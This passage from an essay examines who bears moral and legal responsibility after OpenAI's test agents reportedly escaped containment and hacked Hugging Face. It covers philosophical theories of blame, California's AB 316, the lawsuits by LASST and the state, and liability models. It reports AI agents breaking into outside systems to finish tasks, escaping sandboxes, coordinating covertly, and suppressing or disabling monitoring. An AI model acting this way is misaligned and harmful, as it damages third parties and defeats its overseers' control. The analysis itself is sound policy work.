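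It is harder to say which people deserve the blame, because the people who knew about the agents' message board seem not to have been the ones with authority over the restart. The leaders of the response can say they did not know an important fact, and the responders who found the board may not have known that anyone would resume the tests without taking it into account.

*Mind the Gap* (Goetze 2022) contrasts two views of when people are to blame for acting in ignorance. Michael Zimmerman holds that they are to blame only if their ignorance goes back to an earlier act that they knew was wrong. George Sher holds that they can be to blame without ever being aware of acting wrongly, provided their ignorance comes from the beliefs, desires and dispositions that make them who they are.

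On Zimmerman's view, OpenAI's leaders probably have an excuse unless one of them knowingly skipped a check or ignored a warning. On Sher's view, a leader who never asked what the agents had been using the service for could be to blame, if that failure reflected the leader's own priorities. The public record doesn't show which of these happened. Lawsuits and investigations could uncover who knew what, but they cannot resolve the disagreement between Zimmerman and Sher.

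### How much blame for an unlikely disaster

Someone who took an unreasonable risk does not necessarily deserve blame in proportion to all the harm that resulted. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, describes Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's argument that all owners of automated cars impose a similar small risk on other people, so an owner whose car kills somebody differs from the rest only in having bad luck. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin therefore want all users to share the responsibility through compulsory insurance or a tax.

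The same reasoning applies to careless developers. Suppose a thousand companies each run a test that has one chance in a thousand of killing a thousand people. Each company imposes an expected loss of one life, and on average one test ends in disaster. If blame depends on the choice, all the companies deserve the same amount, probably much less than the public would want to inflict on the company whose test killed a thousand people. If blame depends on the outcome, that company gets an enormous amount of blame because of bad luck, and the others get none even though they behaved just as badly.

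People ordinarily mix the two. They condemn a reckless driver who kills someone more harshly than an equally reckless one who gets home safely. Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck and disagree about whether the difference is fair.

A defender of the risk argument can reply that people owe more care when the possible harm is greater. A company that exposes strangers to a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills a thousand people, without taking exceptional precautions, has acted very badly even if nothing happens. This reply justifies more blame than the low probability might suggest, but not blame on the scale of the disaster, because the company chose the risk and not the deaths. Part of Danaher's retribution gap therefore survives, since the company deserves much less blame than the victims' losses seem to call for.

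In the July case the mismatch is small, because another escape was fairly likely after the events of May, June and early July, and the damage to Hugging Face was limited. If the agents had destroyed the company's datasets, the July 7 decision would have been no worse, but the demand for punishment would surely have been much greater. The mismatch would be greatest if an unlikely first escape caused a catastrophe.

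### The human as commander

Some philosophers question whether machines act independently at all. Nyholm begins with two crashes in 2016. In February, a Google self-driving car hit a bus in California, and Google accepted "some responsibility". In May, a man died when his Tesla, in autopilot mode, hit a truck that its sensors had missed, and Tesla insisted that the customer is always in control and responsible. Nyholm thinks it is clear that some humans are responsible in such cases, and that the difficult question is which ones.

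Nyholm grants that an automated car is a limited agent. It pursues a goal, follows rules and operates under a supervisor who can take over or stop it, but it cannot discuss its reasons or defend its conduct against criticism. Since people set its goals, Nyholm regards the car as their junior collaborator. He compares this with an adult and a child who rob a bank together. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult started the robbery and supervises it, so the adult is responsible.

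He suggests finding the responsible person by asking questions such as who supervises the machine, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it, and who broadly understands how it works. For the July tests, the answer to almost all of these is OpenAI.

Köhler (2020), in *Responsible AI?*, reaches a similar conclusion by separating two kinds of autonomy. A strongly autonomous agent chooses its own objectives, whereas a weakly autonomous one chooses only the means to objectives somebody else set. If Smith hires Jones to service his car and Jones does not do it, Jones rather than Smith is to blame for an undetected fault, because Jones is strongly autonomous. If Jackson orders a dog to destroy his neighbour's furniture, the dog decides how to tear it up but Jackson is to blame. Köhler thinks machines are weakly autonomous, like the dog, so the blame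 stays with the people who set their objectives.

Much of this fits the July agents. OpenAI had given them tasks, and the attack was a means of solving them. But nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack, whereas Jackson ordered the damage. A closer comparison is a dog that bites a stranger while fetching a ball. To decide whether the owner is to blame, people would ask whether the dog had bitten anyone before and why it was off its lead. These are questions about negligence, so when nobody ordered the harm, the command argument leads back to the argument about risk.

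The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich makes that connection explicitly. According to Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, he argues that a commander who cannot control a particular harm by an autonomous weapon still controls the risk of it. He keeps the traditional requirement of control but applies it to the risk instead of the harm. His argument has the same difficulty with proportion, because control over a small risk is a weak basis for heavy blame.

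Nyholm also concedes that responsibility gaps could appear if people lost control of advanced robots that no longer collaborated with them. The July agents came close to this for about eleven days, when they were active on the internet apparently without anyone at OpenAI knowing. However, OpenAI had not given up control, because it could have stopped its tests at any time. It also could not see the agents partly because of its own decisions about monitoring. A harder case would be a system that its makers could neither observe nor switch off, despite having tried to keep both abilities.

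Keeping a person in the process may not help much either. Buddeberg's *Shared Responsibility for the Use of AI* discusses calls for a "human in the loop", someone who stands between the machine and its effects. But Lauwaert and Oimann point out that a soldier who orders a drone to fire based on its mistaken information seems less responsible than one who shoots the wrong person with a pistol. If a company asked an employee to approve thousands of agent actions a day, the employee would be easy to blame but would have very little real control.

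### Many hands

On March 6, 1987, the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, and nearly 200 people died. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, and someone else had failed to check them. The ship was unstable, and its designers had not included a light that might have warned the captain. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to say how much responsibility each bears.

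Lauwaert and Oimann argue that such cases are not responsibility gaps, because several people were responsible for the ferry disaster and investigators only had trouble working out each person's share. They give the similar example of someone who steps on chewing gum in the street. Whoever dropped it is to blame but is long gone. Hugging Face was in much the same position between July 16 and July 20, when it knew that agents had attacked it but not whose they were.

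Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that every responsibility gap attributed to AI comes down to one of two problems philosophers already knew from other fields. If only individuals can be responsible, the gap is a case of the problem of many hands. If groups can be responsible too, the question is whether a collective agent, such as a company, deserves the blame. Naoe (2025) likewise describes responsibility as unevenly distributed across networks of people and artefacts.

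The July attack fits this analysis better than many of the philosophers' imaginary cases do. Different people missed or mishandled the warnings of May, June and July, and each failure looks minor on its own. Explaining how these small communication failures in a large organisation led to a serious accident doesn't require a theory of machine autonomy.

But a lone programmer could also release an agent that does something nobody could have foreseen. There would be no colleagues or company to share the blame, so Matthias's original problem would remain. Llorca Albareda's reduction also locates a gap without closing it. If each of ten employees has a good excuse, dividing responsibility among them does not make any of them blameworthy. Those who think somebody must still be at fault then have to blame the company itself.

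### The company as an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have given the best-known account of how a company can be an agent in its own right. In their view, a group can form judgements and pursue goals that are not simply the sum of its members'. For example, three managers might agree to restart a test only if the escape route is closed and the monitoring is adequate.

| Manager | Is the route closed? | Is the monitoring adequate? | Restart? |
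|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the managers vote on each question separately and act on the results, the company restarts the test even though two of the three think it should not. The decision is the group's and results from its voting procedure. Blaming the second and third managers seems unfair, since they thought the restart was wrong, and the first manager did not have enough votes to restart the test alone.

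List and Pettit hold that a group is fit to bear responsibility when it faces a morally important choice, has the understanding and evidence to judge its options, and has the control to choose between them. OpenAI seems to meet these conditions better than any of its employees. It chose whether to restart the tests, the evidence about the message board was within the organisation from late May, and the company had the power to stop.

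A defender of OpenAI could say that a company does not know something merely because one of its staff has noticed it. This is reasonable for a stray remark in a junior employee's notes, but less convincing for the findings of staff whose job was to investigate security alerts. If a company could be to blame only for what its leaders knew, it could avoid blame by having poor ways of reporting bad news to them. Pettit has discussed the ferry disaster as a case where a company can be at fault even though no individual was seriously at fault. The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company.

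A more serious difficulty is that the reasons philosophers give for excusing machines would, applied strictly, also excuse companies. Sparrow held that punishment must cause suffering, and Lauwaert and Oimann require that a responsible agent can feel the effect of other people's reactions. A company has no feelings of its own. Lauwaert and Oimann nevertheless allow that collective responsibility may exist. List and Pettit avoid the problem because their conditions do not mention feeling, but List has accepted the consequence that a sufficiently capable AI system might also qualify as a responsible agent.

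Defenders of corporate blame can answer that a company's members feel shame and anger on its behalf and can change what it does in response to criticism. This distinguishes companies from today's AI systems, but it makes a company's fitness for blame depend on its members again. Blaming a company also does little for people who want a particular person punished, and Danaher expected most people to want that.

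### Blame practices that adapt

The arguments so far assume that people are responsible only if they have certain capacities, such as control or knowledge. Other philosophers start from what people do when they hold each other responsible. Oimann and Tollon trace this approach to Peter Strawson, who argued in 1962 that reactions such as resentment are the basis of moral responsibility and do not merely follow from it. They place Daniel Tigard in this tradition. He thinks technology creates no responsibility gap because our practices are flexible and include several kinds of response, such as holding someone accountable for a harm or asking them to answer for it.

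This approach is attractive after an accident like the one in July because Hugging Face could demand an explanation, its users could withdraw their trust, and California could sue, all without first agreeing on who controlled the agents. People have also long been used to resenting companies, even though companies differ from human beings in many ways.

Tigard's approach is less useful for deciding who should bear blame in a disputed case. If practice alone determined who deserves blame, a crowd that blamed an innocent technician would be right by definition. Oimann and Tollon raise a similar problem about a society that began to hold young children morally responsible. Philosophers in Strawson's tradition usually reply that a reaction must also be fitting. But the natural way to explain why resentment towards a small child does not fit is to point to the child's limited understanding and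 control, and requiring understanding and control is what produced the responsibility gap.

Hyungrae Noh, a philosopher at Pusan National University in South Korea, would extend the practice to machines. BetaNews' *Researchers say traditional blame models don't work when AI causes harm* reports on his November 2025 paper in the journal *Topoi*. Traditional ethics relies on intention, free will and conscious understanding, which AI systems lack, while developers and users often cannot predict what the systems will do. Noh concludes that everyone involved should share responsibility, including the AI systems that helped shape the outcome.

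There is some evidence that people already think this way. *Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency*, a meta-analysis of psychological experiments, found that people treat some AI systems as moral agents without believing they are conscious or have free will. People also assign some of the responsibility to users, programmers and manufacturers, including those they do not think acted wrongly.

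The second finding may reflect a recognition that someone can owe a response to a harm without having done wrong, or just a wish to blame somebody. It is also unclear what giving the AI a share of responsibility would achieve. If responsibility were a fixed quantity, any share assigned to OpenAI's agents would reduce the company's. Noh's proposal is safer if the shares can add up to more than 100%, because blaming the agents would then not reduce the blame on their makers.

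### Answering for harm without fault

The lorry driver who killed a child did nothing wrong, but it would be callous of him to shrug and drive on. Kiener uses this judgement to argue that people must answer for a harm, even if they were not at fault, when they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. Everyone who drives has such an obligation, so the child's parents may ask the driver to explain what happened, show that he took care, and acknowledge his part in it. Sometimes he should also apologise.

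Kiener bases this duty on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a person who cannot act on a good reason still has to do the next best thing. A parent who fails to take the children to the beach today ought to take them tomorrow, or make it up to them some other way. Likewise, a driver who meant to keep pedestrians safe and failed owes the family an answer.

Many people pass this test when Kiener applies it to a self-driving vehicle. The engineers who wrote its software, the team that tested it, the officials who checked its compliance, the designers of its warning signals and the person using it may all have to answer. He therefore thinks AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap, and that the practical difficulty is dealing with so much of it. Victims could receive a sincere answer from each of these people and still not know who should change what.

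Goetze gives the duty to a narrower group, the computing professionals who developed the system. On this view, there may be nobody to blame for what an autonomous system does, but its developers must still take responsibility because of the special connection between their own agency and the system, which Goetze calls moral entanglement. Goetze prefers this duty to rules imposed by a court or a professional body because it grows out of moral norms that people already accept. Goetze also warns that leaving responsibility vague lets developers accept praise for their inventions while avoiding calls to repair the damage.

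A duty to answer requires more than a duty to report. Kiener distinguishes an answer, which gives a person's reasons for acting, from a causal explanation of what happened. A chronology like the one in OpenAI's technical report mostly explains causes. Hugging Face could also ask why the people who approved the restart thought it was safe enough, and what they thought they owed to outsiders. OpenAI's admission that early signals "should have triggered" a faster response is a partial answer of this kind.

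Neither Kiener nor Goetze offers anything to people who want punishment, because a developer who answers fully for a blameless accident has met the duty without being punished. Lauwaert and Oimann think that society could accept this. Engineers can often prevent a repeat by repairing the system, and a community can affirm a victim's worth without a culprit, as it does at a funeral. The philosopher Peter Königs also thinks that gaps exist but need not be a problem. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap that leaves everyone unmoved makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one.

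Champagne's objection is partly about words, and it leaves open how bad a gap would be. The events of July are a more practical reason for caution. OpenAI's technical repair of July 5 did not contain the agents, and the company later had to change its rules for staff as well. It could do that without blaming anyone, but it first had to learn what particular people had seen and why they had not acted on it.

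Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, denies that present-day AI creates a culpability gap but accepts that there are gaps in accountability and active responsibility, two of the other kinds that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguished. If that is right, correctly deciding who deserves blame for the July 7 restart would not by itself give the public an explanation or make the next test safer.

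## The view that "the model did it" protects developers

A court can hold a company liable without deciding whether anyone there deserves blame. But the plaintiff must prove certain facts, called the elements of the claim, and American legislators and judges defined most of these with human wrongdoers in mind. When an AI agent does the harmful act by itself, some of those facts may not exist.

If "the model did it" protected developers, a developer would be better off the more independently its agent had acted. The developer would also keep deciding which tests to run, how to guard them and what to publish, and no court could correct it.

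### Why American law may not reach the developer

In the week OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, explained in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* why the company might escape liability. He compared the agents with a human employee. If an employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been liable under *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), the doctrine behind vicarious liability, however carefully it had hired, trained or instructed that person.

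OpenAI's agents are not employees, and American law does not treat them as persons who owe duties to others. An employer answers for a wrong that its employee committed. If the agent's act does not count as a wrong, the developer has nothing to answer for. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, also doubts that courts are ready to treat something non-human as they treat a person, according to The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*

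Lawmakers could change this by giving AI systems legal duties. Weil thinks developers would then be liable for some, but not all, of what their agents did. A nightclub is liable if its bouncer works the door too roughly and breaks a customer's arm, but not if he abandons his post to attack a romantic rival. Likewise, a developer would be liable for an agent that broke the law while trying to finish its assigned task, but probably not for one pursuing a goal it picked up in training that nobody intended.

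The July agents resemble the rough bouncer, because they were trying to do well on OpenAI's test. But the rule would perversely hold a developer liable for an agent that was too eager to do its job, while protecting a developer whose agent had formed aims of its own, which is the more dangerous failure. Developers would also have a reason to argue in court that their models were badly misaligned.

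Judges would also have to determine the agent's motive. Hugging Face and METR disagreed about the July agents' motive, but both motives they suggested fall within the task, so the disagreement would not have changed the result here. In another case it might, and much of the evidence would be the agent's written reasoning, which it can falsify.

The comparison with a bouncer is open to challenge because the nightclub did nothing to make its bouncer jealous, whereas a developer's training produces whatever aims its model has. A judge could reasonably treat those aims as the developer's own work. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI and liability by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, raises the same issue by asking whether owners of a rogue AI would claim that it had acted outside the scope of its duties.

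Hacking law, which Schneier wanted prosecutors to use, is no easier to apply. Weil points out that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who "intentionally" access a computer without authorisation, and nobody has produced evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told AFP (carried by The Straits Times) that a criminal case would probably fail because the company or someone in it would have to have been at least reckless. He described this as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and building or prompting the system anyway.

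Calo's description is stricter than the usual American definition of recklessness, which is consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. OpenAI seems not to have been reckless under his version, because before it resumed the tests it closed some of the weak points the agents had used and reported the flaw to the software's maker. People who were sure of another escape would have had little reason to do either. Under the usual definition, the July 7 restart comes closer to a crime, provided that someone who approved it knew of the risk. Even then, recklessness would not satisfy a statute that requires intentional access.

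That leaves negligence. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, broke it and thereby caused the injury. Weil expected Hugging Face to find this difficult because there is no agreed standard of reasonable care for training, testing and containing an advanced model, developers cannot reliably check whether a model has the aims they want, and the defendant holds the relevant evidence. He thought Hugging Face's best argument was that OpenAI had relaxed the models' safeguards, but a company may have good reason to do that to learn what a model can do. American courts are also often unwilling to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, and Hugging Face's main loss was probably cleanup costs.

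The victim also has to want to sue. On July 31, Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, called for a way to hold companies accountable for mistakes that lead to cyberattacks, but said his company would not take legal action for now. Hugging Face had worked with OpenAI to deal with the breach, and a company in that position may prefer cooperation to an uncertain lawsuit.

OpenAI's chronology, published after Weil wrote, weakens his point about negligence. He called OpenAI's precautions "not obviously careless", but a month later the public learned about the earlier escapes, the decision to resume the tests and the unused monitors. A jury can understand those facts without any theory of how to train a safe model. OpenAI also said that its newer monitors would have caught the agents in time, which gives a plaintiff much of what it needs to prove causation.

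However, the public knows most of this only because OpenAI published it and let METR read the agents' transcripts. A court can order a defendant to hand over documents, but the plaintiff first needs enough facts to start the case. American law therefore gives the most protection to developers that disclose little.

### Agency laundering

Blaming the machine can protect a company even where the law does not. Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham use the term "agency laundering" for hiding one's own part in a harm behind a technology. This can work even if everything the company says about the technology is true. The algorithm may really be complex, and nobody may have chosen that particular result.

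*Request for Signature* (2025), a letter from the Children's Advocacy Institute to California's governor, reports that a companion chatbot from Glimpse AI urged a user who had identified themselves as a child to die by suicide. When a researcher complained, the company declined to act, describing moderation of such conversations as "censorship" of its "AI's language and thoughts". Glimpse AI could have changed its software, so its refusal was a business decision, which its appeal to the chatbot's thoughts obscured.

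OpenAI's statement that no human directed its agents is harder to judge. It would have been laundering if the company had stopped there, but OpenAI also published the warnings it had missed and admitted that it should have responded to them sooner. The California Attorney General nevertheless accuses it of "self-serving statements" that encouraged science-fiction ideas about rogue AI, and of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. If he can show that OpenAI withheld serious incidents, its openness about July will count for less.

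Agency laundering mainly affects customers, voters and legislators. If they see an incident as something the technology did, they will not see a human decision that someone other than the developer should be making, and the developer will remain free to decide.

### What California's AB 316 changed

California banned the autonomy defence before any company had won with it. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect on January 1, 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under this section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not raise the defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

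The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the defence when it wrote *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). Its example of an attempt came from Canada, where an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, in 2022 that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02 in damages and fees. The dispute was about information on the airline's own website, so it is weak evidence of how an American court would treat an agent that broke into a stranger's computers.

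Banning an argument that was likely to fail can still be useful. The Children's Advocacy Institute, which co-sponsored the bill, argued that wealthy companies could otherwise spend years litigating an undecided question and delay paying the people they had injured. It compared the ban to a dog-bite lawsuit, in which a negligent owner cannot blame the dog.

The ban still lets defendants present any other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault, which is the share of the fault that belongs to somebody else. The version that both committees analysed did not include these exceptions. The trade association TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that the bill might keep out evidence on these three subjects. The Children's Advocacy Institute later told the governor that Senate amendments had removed the opposition, so the exceptions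 appear to have been a concession that secured a unanimous vote.

A defendant can therefore use much the same evidence for a banned argument and a permitted one. OpenAI could not defend itself before a California jury by arguing that its agents attacked Hugging Face on their own, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen hundreds of supposedly isolated agents finding one another and attacking an outside company. The Assembly's Judiciary Committee had hoped that the bill would stop defendants from arguing that an AI acted unforeseeably, but the final text still allows that argument.

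Section 1714.46 may matter most in arguments about causation. Under American law, a third party's independent act can sometimes relieve an earlier careless person of liability, and a developer might have claimed that its AI agent was such a third party. The section makes it hard to present the AI as a separate wrongdoer, so the developer has to argue about what its own people could have foreseen.

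If Hugging Face ever sued, OpenAI could argue comparative fault and ask a jury to leave part of the loss with Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes two flaws in Hugging Face's software for processing datasets that could support this argument. One exposed local files, including credentials, and the other let an attacker run code on a production machine.

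AB 316 does not give injured people a new claim. TechNet feared that the bill would create strict liability, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that it left the basis of liability unchanged. A supporter, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, agreed that the bill would not make a case easier to prove. An agent is still not an employee, hacking statutes still require intent or knowledge, and plaintiffs still have to prove negligence when they allege it. Most of the protection that Weil described comes from these limits on existing claims rather than from an autonomy defence, so AB 316 leaves most of it in place.

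### The nonprofit's lawsuit

On September 29, 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, or causing such access. It also alleges that OpenAI took or used data and introduced a "computer contaminant". LASST cites section 1714.46 to preempt the defense that the agents, not the company, did the hacking.

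The computer crime law lets the owner or lessee of a computer sue for damages, and LASST is neither, so it relies on California's Unfair Competition Law. Under that law, a private party can challenge a business practice as unlawful because it breaks another statute, or as unfair in itself. The party must have lost money or property. ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that LASST says it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the incident.

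California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, in a case that a doctors' association brought against the insurer Aetna. The court held that an organisation can sue if it spent resources responding to a threat to its existing mission. OpenAI could still reply that explaining AI incidents is LASST's ordinary work.

LASST also has to prove knowledge. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST alleges employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", the latter meaning that they deliberately avoided confirming something they strongly suspected. LASST points out that OpenAI disabled its agents' cyber guardrails and gave them tasks they could not solve as intended. These decisions show that OpenAI accepted a risk, but not that anyone there suspected a break-in at another company and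 looked away. LASST's case would be much stronger if internal documents showed that somebody knew before July that agents had used Hugging Face accounts in May.

Section 1714.46 may help LASST less than it hopes, because the section concerns harm to the plaintiff and the agents attacked Hugging Face, not LASST. A judge could decide that the time LASST spent on the incident is too remote from what the agents did.

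LASST wants court orders, not damages. One would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation. OpenAI does not accept that it ever did so, and this order alone might change little about its testing. Another would stop unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public, and could cover OpenAI's testing methods. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes to change how the whole industry develops models. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* quotes LASST as writing that developers cannot avoid the consequences of unsafe actions "just by claiming that 'an AI did it'". An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called the attack "a serious incident" and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

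### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the same two organisations on November 16, after an investigation his office had announced in September (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). He also relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent practices, and on public nuisance, an old doctrine against conditions that endanger a whole community.

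Both of the state's claims are about what people at OpenAI decided and said, so the agents' independence is much less of an obstacle than in LASST's case. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight, while it was missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. If that is true, OpenAI can't defend itself by saying the agents acted alone, because people made the assurances. For the nuisance claim, Bonta has to show that OpenAI's way of testing endangers the public, but not that anyone ordered an attack. He also has to persuade a court that a company's internal software tests can be a public nuisance, which is an unusual use of the doctrine.

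The title page of the state's complaint cites the statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance but not section 1714.46, and the opening summary does not mention AB 316. This does not weaken the case, because the section creates no claim of its own and matters only when a defendant blames the AI. Bonta could still invoke it if OpenAI did that.

The complaint's figure of more than 80 losses of control does not mean 80 attacks on outsiders, IBTimes UK notes. Bonta's statement, reported in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, could suggest otherwise because it calls the July attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK also reports the state's allegation that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents by the time of the lawsuit. If both numbers are right, OpenAI had counted more than 50 losses of control that it had not publicly disclosed.

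One alleged incident would be harder to excuse than the July attack. On September 20, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent allegedly escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but according to the complaint, nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until people intervened. Calo had predicted that OpenAI could rely on the lack of precedent the first time but that later defendants could not. He said that proving such an incident was foreseeable "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

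The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, end the alleged nuisance, and give up any resulting profits, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for every violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could reach a far higher figure, for example by counting each misled customer as a violation. But the orders matter more than the money, because a judge who dictated how OpenAI must secure and monitor its tests would take over part of the authority that developers now have.

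OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI company has identified. It also pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has added. The reply could help OpenAI show that it met its industry's ordinary standard. But if every major developer knows about the problem, it is harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

Neither case had produced a reported ruling when the state sued, and all of LASST's and Bonta's claims about OpenAI's conduct remain allegations. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic also regards liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question.

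### Europe's product liability rules

The European Union has gone further than California for people injured by a product. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive's preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.

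The directive also makes proof easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the injured person has shown to be likely. Weil saw the lack of an agreed standard of care and the developer's control of the evidence as major obstacles in the United States, and AB 316 removes neither.

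Hugging Face would nevertheless have had no claim under the directive. Only individuals can claim, and the directive does not cover damage to data that people use for professional purposes. A manufacturer is also not liable for a product it never put on the market or into service, and OpenAI never released the research model behind most of the July activity. Manufacturers can usually escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, so foreseeability still matters. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to ease negligence claims over AI, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

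American product law has a similar limit, because it mainly covers things that a company supplies to others. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a lawsuit Florida filed in June with claims of negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT. In those cases, the harm allegedly came from a product that millions of people use. An agent that escapes during testing harms strangers before the developer has supplied it to anyone, so product liability would probably not help the victims.

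### The case for strict liability

Weil proposes strict liability for developing the most advanced AI models. American courts already apply this rule to blasting with explosives, crop dusting and keeping wild animals, because these activities remain dangerous even when people take reasonable care. Someone who keeps a tiger must pay for an attack even if the cage was well built.

Weil saw the July attack as a good illustration because OpenAI had written rules against such conduct, trained its models to follow them and isolated the tests, and the agents attacked anyway. The August chronology weakens the example, since OpenAI had left out some obvious precautions. Findings that Bonta cites in the state's complaint support Weil's argument better. OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a month later it published research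 finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If careful supervision fails more often as models improve, negligence law will leave more of the losses with the victims.

Strict liability could also solve the problem with the bouncer. Weil describes bills in Rhode Island and New York that would make somebody liable whenever an AI system does something that would be a legal wrong if a human did it. The developer would pay if neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended the conduct or was careless about it. Nobody would have to determine whether the agent was pursuing its task or an aim of its own.

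A harder problem is that an agent could cause more damage than its developer can pay for. Weil would require developers to carry insurance from the time they start using a model internally, or even earlier. When conduct creates a risk too large for insurers to cover, he would have courts consider punitive damages on top of compensation, even if the actual harm was small. A minor break-in could then cost a developer a great deal if it could easily have been a disaster. But the United States Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive awards should rarely reach ten times the compensation, which is small for a minor break-in.

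The technology industry's main objection is economic. During the debate on AB 316, TechNet warned that heightened and unpredictable liability for every AI-driven action would discourage companies from investing in AI. Tokson notes that others prefer to ask whether the company was negligent or the harm was an unavoidable accident. Weil's supporters can reply that somebody has to bear the loss from an unavoidable accident, and that it is fairer for the loss to fall on a developer who chose to run the test and hoped to profit from the model than on a stranger.

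OpenAI ran its July tests partly to find out how dangerous its models were. Under strict liability, a developer would pay for every escape during such a test, so it might test less. But it would also pay for harm after release, and if it skipped tests, it would be releasing models whose dangers it did not understand. This encourages testing only if the developer expects to be caught and to be able to pay.

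Judges may also hesitate to extend the doctrine. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many courts follow, describes it as a rule for activities with a highly significant risk of physical harm, whereas a break-in like the one at Hugging Face causes mostly financial loss. Strict liability for frontier AI would therefore probably have to come from legislators. It would leave developers free to choose their own precautions, but if insurance were compulsory, they would have to convince an insurer that their tests were safe enough to cover.

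### The legal routes compared

| Legal route | What the plaintiff or prosecutor has to prove | Main obstacle in a case like the July attack |
|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | An employee committed a wrong in the course of their work | An agent is neither an employee nor a legal person, and the rule might not cover an agent with its own aims even if it were |
| Federal hacking law | Someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation | No evidence that anyone at the developer intended the access |
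| California's hacking law, through the Unfair Competition Law | The developer knowingly accessed the computer or caused the access, and the plaintiff lost money or property as a result | Knowledge or wilful blindness is hard to show, and the victim of the hack may not be the one suing |
| Negligence | The developer owed a duty of care, broke it and caused the loss | There is no agreed standard of care, the developer holds the evidence, and AB 316 lets it contest foreseeability and point to the fault of others |
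| Fraudulent business practices | The developer's statements about safety were likely to mislead the public | The claim depends on what the developer said, so a company that promised little is safer |
| Public nuisance | The developer's conduct unreasonably endangers the community | Courts have little experience of applying the doctrine to internal software tests |
| EU product liability | A defective product caused damage to an individual | Companies cannot claim, and a model that the developer never released falls outside the rules |
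| Strict liability for dangerous activities, as Weil proposes | The activity caused the kind of harm that makes it dangerous | It would probably need new legislation, and the developer may be unable to pay for a disaster |

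## The view that safety institutes and technical regulators gain authority

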